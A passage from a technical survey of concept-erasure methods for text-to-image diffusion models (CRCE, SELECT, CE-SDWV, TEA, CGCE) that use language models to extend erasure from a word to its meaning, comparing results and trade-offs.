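The stories are little evidence of how often people write such prompts. The most common prompts in DiffusionDB have between 6 and 12 tokens, and few people would write 60 words of careful prose to get one picture. The stories are more useful for testing whether an edit responds to the meaning of a whole passage, as EMMA's descriptions do for objects. They may also resemble what some generators receive, since services such as DALL-E 3 have used a language model to expand a user's short request into a detailed description.

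## Extending erasure from a word to its meaning

If a prompt for a "pooch" still produces a dog after "dog" is erased, the developer can train the edit on both words. Other repairs change the text that the erased word is mapped to, alter the vectors that represent the prompt, modify the text encoder, or add a classifier that checks every prompt. All of these repairs need to specify what the concept covers, and the five below use a language model to do this.

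### Training on equivalents and neighbours

CRCE, from Xue and colleagues, extends ESD. ChatGPT lists 15 equivalent expressions to erase along with the target and 15 close concepts to keep. For "horse", the equivalents include "mare", "steed" and "racehorse", and the neighbours include "donkey", "mule" and "zebra". ChatGPT also rates its certainty about each entry, on a scale from "very high" to "very low". The loss is

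$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{ESD}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'}w_{c'}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(c')-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\|_2^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}w_r\,\|\epsilon_\theta(r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\|_2^2$$

Here c′ is an equivalent, r is a neighbour, and ε_target is the training target that ESD computes from the concept's name. The second term pulls the prediction for each equivalent towards ε_target. The third keeps the prediction for each neighbour close to the original model's. The weights w are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, from the highest certainty to the lowest. Each training step uses M = 5 equivalents and N = 3 neighbours, drawn at random.

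In the earlier dog example, ESD's target for one cell of the grid was 0.16. CRCE gives "puppy" the same target, while "cat" must keep its original value. If the model still predicts 0.24 for "puppy", the squared difference of 0.0064 counts in full at very high certainty and a fifth as much at very low certainty.

The lists form the CorefConcept dataset, which covers 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. Xue and colleagues train on ten equivalents and ten neighbours per concept and test on the other five of each, so their results measure how far an edit generalises beyond the terms it was trained on.

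The list also determines what the concept includes. CRCE tries to erase "mare" and "pony" along with "horse", whereas Wang and colleagues, in their test with context words, counted both as neighbours that an edit should preserve.

### What wider coverage does to neighbours

The table gives the object results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A vision-language model classified each picture by whether it showed the concept, and the retained shares in brackets are calculated from the resulting rates. Lower is better for the equivalents and higher is better for the neighbours.

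| Method | Equivalents on CRCE's training list | Held-out equivalents | Held-out neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.2% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| ESD | 37.7% (43%) | 39.9% (44%) | 69.9% (87%) |
| UCE | 8.5% (10%) | 8.4% (9%) | 14.6% (18%) |
| Receler | 6.5% (7%) | 7.1% (8%) | 8.7% (11%) |
| MACE | 12.1% (14%) | 9.1% (10%) | 68.8% (85%) |
| CRCE | 12.8% (15%) | 26.3% (29%) | 79.6% (99%) |

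Receler removes nearly every equivalent of the erased concept, but also nearly every neighbouring concept. Some of its pictures were plain colour, so its low rate for equivalents is hardly a success. UCE did similar damage here, although in EMMA it removed only 9% of the pictures of similar objects. The results evidently depend heavily on settings, so the figures for these two methods may not apply elsewhere.

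CRCE keeps almost all the neighbours, but MACE removes more of the held-out equivalents, 90% against CRCE's 71%. Xue and colleagues describe CRCE as the most balanced method. For objects, the better choice depends on the developer's priorities, and one who mainly wants to erase dogs would choose MACE. The case for CRCE is much stronger with celebrities. MACE reduced recognition of the people it should have kept from 93.2% to 30.4%, while CRCE reduced it only to 87.0%.

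Comparing with ESD helps separate the effect of the list from the difficulty of the phrases. ESD trained on none of the equivalents, and its retained share is about the same for both groups (43% and 44%), so they are about equally hard to erase. CRCE lowers the share by 28 points for the phrases on its list and by 15 points for the others, so about half of the improvement carried over to wordings the model had not trained on.

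That is probably optimistic, because Xue and colleagues tried 16 combinations of M and N, and the one they chose had the lowest rate for held-out equivalents. The median rate was 36%, not far below ESD's 40%. If we use the median rates for both groups, less than a quarter of the improvement carries over. The researchers attribute the poor results at high values of M and N to interference between too many phrases. But all four combinations in which M equals N did worse than plain ESD, even the one with a single equivalent and a single neighbour per step, so such interference can't be the only cause.

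Also, not all of the held-out phrases are implicit prompts. Four of the five for "horse" contain the word itself, as in "Arabian horse" and "wild horse", so an edit could pass much of this test without generalizing to descriptions.

The certainty weights seem to help. When Xue and colleagues set every weight to 1, the rate for held-out equivalents rose from 26.3% to 36.0%. They also replaced ChatGPT's list with random points from a sphere around the target in CLIP's space, and the rate rose to 62.4%. This is what we would expect from the distances between "dog", "cat" and "guide dog".

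Erasing a list of equivalent phrases can also damage other concepts. The list for the Joker includes "Gotham City antagonist", and after the edit the model could no longer draw Batman properly, because Stable Diffusion links Gotham City closely with Batman.

### Choosing where the erased word leads

Many methods redirect the target's name to an anchor, as concept ablation redirects "Grumpy Cat" to "cat". In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of anchor also determines how widely an edit affects related concepts.

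They tested five kinds of anchor on ten targets, including a corgi, a knife and the Eiffel Tower. Anchors that overlapped with the target, such as other expressions for it, erased it least. Unrelated anchors erased it well but did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise was what they call a sibling exclusive concept, which belongs to the same category as the target but has defining features that rule the target out, as a pear's rule out a banana.

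SELECT takes the target's name and has the language model DeepSeek propose siblings. Two tests then rank them. The first uses BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to check how strongly a candidate calls up words associated with the target:

$$U(a,c)=\frac{S(a,c)}{S(c,c)}$$

S(a,c) is the average probability that BERT gives to the words associated with target c when the sentence is about candidate a. Suppose the target is "car" and the associated words are "road" and "wheel". If their average probability is 0.10 for "car", 0.08 for "van" and 0.03 for "boat" (invented numbers), then U is 0.8 for the van and 0.3 for the boat. Candidates with a low U pass, because an anchor that shares the car's associations could lead the model to generate cars again.

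The second test substitutes each remaining candidate for the target in ordinary prompts and uses a language model to score how natural the resulting sentences are. The most natural candidate becomes the anchor, and the next best go on a list of concepts to protect. An existing erasure method then makes the edit using the anchor and this list.

Zhang and colleagues combined SELECT with SPEED, a method that calculates new weights directly, and erased nine targets. These are the average rates at which CLIP still recognised the target:

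| Prompt | Original model | SPEED with a general anchor such as "sky" | SPEED with SELECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's name | 98.3% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| Synonyms and variants | 94.6% | 44.1% | 7.6% |

The retained share for synonyms falls from 47% to 8%, and the model still draws the neighbouring concepts in 92.5% of images, slightly more than with the general anchor. A few concepts were harder to erase. Synonyms for "garbage truck" still produced a garbage truck in 22% of images, while those for "banana" and "pig" produced none.

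Synonyms leak much less with SELECT even though it never trains on them, partly because the comparison was weak. With the general anchor, the word "dog" itself still produced a dog in 74.5% of images, so the concept had barely been erased. The choice of anchor may also matter because a nearby wording receives only part of an edit's correction. A partial push from a banana towards a pear may be enough to produce a pear, while a partial push towards the sky leaves a banana. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

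The method has a problem when a developer erases many related concepts, because a good sibling for one target may itself be another target. For celebrities, Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the protected siblings with a fixed list of 100 people to keep. With this list, SELECT made MACE's erasure slightly more thorough, reducing recognition of the erased people from 2.5% to 1.6%, but recognition of the people to keep also fell, from 79.0% to 76.9%.

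### Removing what related words have in common

Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CE-SDWV*, change the prompt's vectors before they reach the U-Net, without changing the generator's weights. GPT-4 first supplies words related to the target and sentences that use them. CLIP's text encoder turns the sentences into vectors, and *CE-SDWV* collects the vectors for the related words and the end markers. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions in which these vectors vary most. The sentences are meant to share only the concept, so the strongest shared directions should represent it.

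When a user enters a prompt, the software removes these directions from every token's vector, because the encoder spreads a concept across the prompt, as the puppy experiment showed. The picture loses some detail as a result. To restore it, the software adjusts the vectors in the later denoising steps to bring the noise predictions back towards the original ones, and discards any part of the adjustment that points along the concept's directions.

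On I2P, this reduced the number of body parts NudeNet detected from 743 to 84, compared with 111 for MACE and 115 for Receler. The count excluding feet, bellies and armpits fell from 362 to 22. I2P's prompts contain few explicit words, so the shared directions must cover much more than GPT-4's vocabulary. The total rose from 84 to 134 when the late adjustment could also move along the concept's directions.

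For objects, the edited model produced the erased object in 9.1% of images and kept 99% of the others. These results look better still, but they are much weaker evidence that erasure extends beyond the word itself. Tu and colleagues built the vocabulary for each object from one template, "an image of" the object in various styles, and tested with the same template. Neither the vocabulary nor the test included synonyms.

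The method also assumes that a concept lies along a few straight directions. This seems to work in CLIP but may work less well with T5, where SAFREE's similar approach largely failed.

### Retraining the text encoder

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changes the text encoder and leaves the image network as it was. It uses pairs of prompts in which one contains the target concept and the other, the anchor prompt, describes much the same scene without it. For nudity, GPT-5.3 Instant wrote 50 prompts with five anchor prompts each, making 250 pairs.

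The encoder is trained against a small network called a discriminator, which takes one token's vector at a time and predicts which kind of prompt it came from. The encoder learns to make that prediction impossible, while a second term keeps its vectors for the anchor prompts close to the original ones. Once the vectors for the two kinds of prompt look alike, the image network has no information from which to draw the target. Training takes about five seconds.

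A bound from Farashah and colleagues explains why this should work:

$$R_{\text{concept}}\le R_{\text{anchor}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

The first R is the rate at which the edited model draws the target for prompts that call for it, and the second is the rate for prompts that don't. Half of d is the largest difference between the rates at which any classifier in a suitable family flags the two kinds of prompt. Suppose the target is dogs, and the model draws one for 1% of dog-free prompts. If the best classifier flags 30% of the dog prompts and 25% of the dog-free ones, the difference is five percentage points, so dog prompts can produce dogs at most 6% of the time.

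The bound is correct, but it applies to an average over a population of prompts. It covers "pooch" only if the dog prompts in that population include "pooch", and training uses just a small sample of the population. The discriminator is also much simpler than the family of classifiers the bound requires, so fooling it doesn't prove that the gap is small.

Evidence that TEA works beyond its sample therefore has to come from tests. On I2P, the most relevant one, TEA cut NudeNet's detections by more than 99%, to eight. Farashah and colleagues also used three sets of prompts from automated attack tools. On average, these prompts succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.1% of the time against TEA. Many of them are optimised strings that no user would type, so they are a weaker test of how TEA handles changes in wording.

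Farashah and colleagues marked the words that carried the concept in every training prompt and repeated the training on those words alone. The attacks' average success rate rose from 1.1% to 11.8%. A word can influence only the tokens after it in CLIP, but the whole prompt in T5, so with either encoder the other tokens keep information about the concept that the image network can use.

TEA also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the average success rate fell from 42.8% to 7.5%. FLUX uses two of the same encoders, so Farashah and colleagues loaded the retrained versions into it without further training. The erasure was weaker there, and the rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. Some of the remaining successes were false alarms on clothed people. On the worst of the three sets, the rate after erasure was 48.1% when measured with NudeNet, but 16.5% when measured with a vision-language model trained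 to assess safety.

Farashah and colleagues tested nudity, artists and celebrities but no everyday objects and no synonyms, which is the main gap for a developer who wants to erase dogs. Their celebrity test used names. After an edit to erase ten people, the classifier recognised them less than 1% of the time, and its accuracy for the people the edit was meant to keep fell from 89.8% to 82.6%.

### Checking the whole prompt with a classifier

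CGCE, from Nguyen and Patel, adds a small classifier and leaves the generator and encoder unchanged. Language models write 1,000 pairs of prompts with and without the target, and the classifier learns to tell their embeddings apart. It compares every token in a prompt with the target's name, gives more weight to the most related tokens, and combines them into one probability for the whole prompt.

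If the probability is below 0.5, the embedding goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise the software moves the embedding in the direction that lowers the probability fastest:

$$\varepsilon_{k+1}=\varepsilon_k-\eta\,\frac{\|\varepsilon_k\|}{\|g_k\|}\,g_k$$

ε is the embedding after k steps, g is the gradient of the classifier's output with extra weight on the related tokens, and η is the step size. One or two steps are usually enough to bring the probability close to zero.

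CGCE did well on indirect prompts for nudity, including the stories without explicit words. Its object test was much narrower. Nguyen and Patel erased "church" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran an automated search for inputs that would bring churches back, but they didn't try synonyms or descriptions of a church. The search succeeded in 16% of cases with CGCE, compared with 58% with ESD and 98% with the original model.

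Descriptions might get past the classifier because of how its training pairs are written. The instructions require one prompt with the word "church" and a similar one without it. In the first example, the harmless prompt is "A tall building with a bell tower", which could easily produce a church. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to treat a description of the target as safe. The instructions for nudity require sexual content but no particular word, which may be why the same design handles indirect prompts for nudity so much better.

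The nudity version of the classifier also wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless captions with CLIP and 11.3% with T5. Nguyen and Patel say these captions hardly change, because harmless tokens have small gradients. But the formula divides by the size of the gradient, so a small gradient gives as long a step as a large one. At the step size used for nudity, each step is as long as the embedding.

CGCE made the images for wrongly flagged captions somewhat worse, lowering their CLIP score from 31.8 to 30.7. ESD and UCE have about the same effect on these captions, but they affect every prompt, while CGCE leaves most harmless ones alone.

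### Stronger settings and what they cost

CE-SDWV, TEA and CGCE each have a setting that controls how much they remove. The table compares the value used in the main experiments with a weaker and a stronger one, all for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For CE-SDWV, the first figure is the number of detections on I2P. For the other two, it is the average success rate of the same three sets of attack prompts. The second figure is the CLIP score on ordinary captions, which is between 31.3 and 31.5 for the original model.

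| Repair | Setting | Weaker | Main experiments | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-SDWV | directions removed: 1, 5 or 9 | 314; 30.88 | 84; 30.80 | 62; 30.43 |
| TEA | balance between erasing and preserving | 5.0%; 30.97 | 1.1%; 30.65 | 0.4%; 30.01 |
| CGCE | step size: 0.1, 1.0 or 1.5 | 16.9%; 31.30 | 3.4%; 31.03 | 0.4%; 30.64 |

In all three, removing more of the target makes ordinary pictures match their captions less well, slightly at first and then more. Going from one direction to five removes almost three quarters of CE-SDWV's remaining detections and lowers the CLIP score by 0.08 points. Going from five to nine removes only another quarter and lowers the score by a further 0.37 points.

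These scores probably understate the damage, because they come from captions about varied everyday scenes. Bui and colleagues found that erasure does most of its harm to concepts close to the target. Testing an edit that erases "church" would mean checking pictures of temples, castles and town halls, which random captions rarely mention. CRCE and SELECT report results for close neighbours of everyday objects, so their evidence about over-erasure is more useful, even though their erasure is less thorough.

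### Can a list ever be complete?

CRCE relies on a list of phrases, but no list can include every way of asking for a dog. There are regional words, breeds, nicknames and any number of descriptions, and a user needs only one that the developer missed. CRCE would fail against these if an edit affected only the listed phrases, but tests show that edits also affect phrases that aren't on the list.

The next table compares how much of the target remained for wordings outside the material that each repair learned from.

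| Repair | Material from the language model | Test wordings outside it | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRCE | 10 equivalents per object | 5 other equivalents | 29% |
| SELECT | siblings of each object | 3 to 5 synonyms or variants | 8% |
| CE-SDWV | sentences about nudity | user prompts from I2P | 11% |
| TEA | 250 pairs about nudity | user prompts from I2P | under 1% |
| CGCE | 1,000 pairs about nudity | user prompts from I2P | 13% |

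In every row, the repair removed most of the target for wordings it had not learned from. The rows are not directly comparable, though, because the first two concern objects and the others nudity. The CE-SDWV and TEA results are also counts of body parts, while the CGCE results are counts of images, made with a more sensitive detector setting.

An experiment in CE-SDWV may explain why. Tu and colleagues varied the number of vectors in the vocabulary from 50 to 4,000. The count on I2P was 93 with 50 vectors and 87 with 4,000, so using 80 times as many vectors made almost no difference to the erasure, though it did improve the pictures of other things. If many wordings for a concept share a few directions in the encoder, a small sample of wordings is enough to find those directions, and the list doesn't have to be complete.

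How far that holds will depend on the concept. Nudity looks much the same whichever prompt produces it, but "dog" covers animals as different as a chihuahua and a wolfhound. Zhang and colleagues found that erasing "dog" depended much more on the choice of anchor than erasing "corgi" did. CRCE's results fit this, since the list helped with the phrases on it about twice as much as with other phrases, and perhaps four times as much at typical settings.

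Lists of things to keep are incomplete too, but this seems to matter less. In Xue and colleagues' test, plain ESD kept 87% of the held-out neighbours and CRCE kept 99%, so protecting ten neighbours prevented nearly all of the damage to five others. For example, preserving mules and zebras apparently also protects donkeys and llamas.

TEA and CGCE learn from whole prompts instead of a list of phrases, so they can respond to a scene described without any telltale word. Their results on users' prompts are good evidence that this works for nudity. But somebody still has to decide which prompts count as examples of the concept. If every training prompt about churches contains the word "church", either method can still end up erasing the word rather than its meaning.

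Nobody has tested TEA and CGCE on EMMA's prompts for everyday objects, so it is still unknown whether they work as well on "a commonly eaten fruit" with a core and seeds as on "apple", and whether the model can still generate pears afterward.
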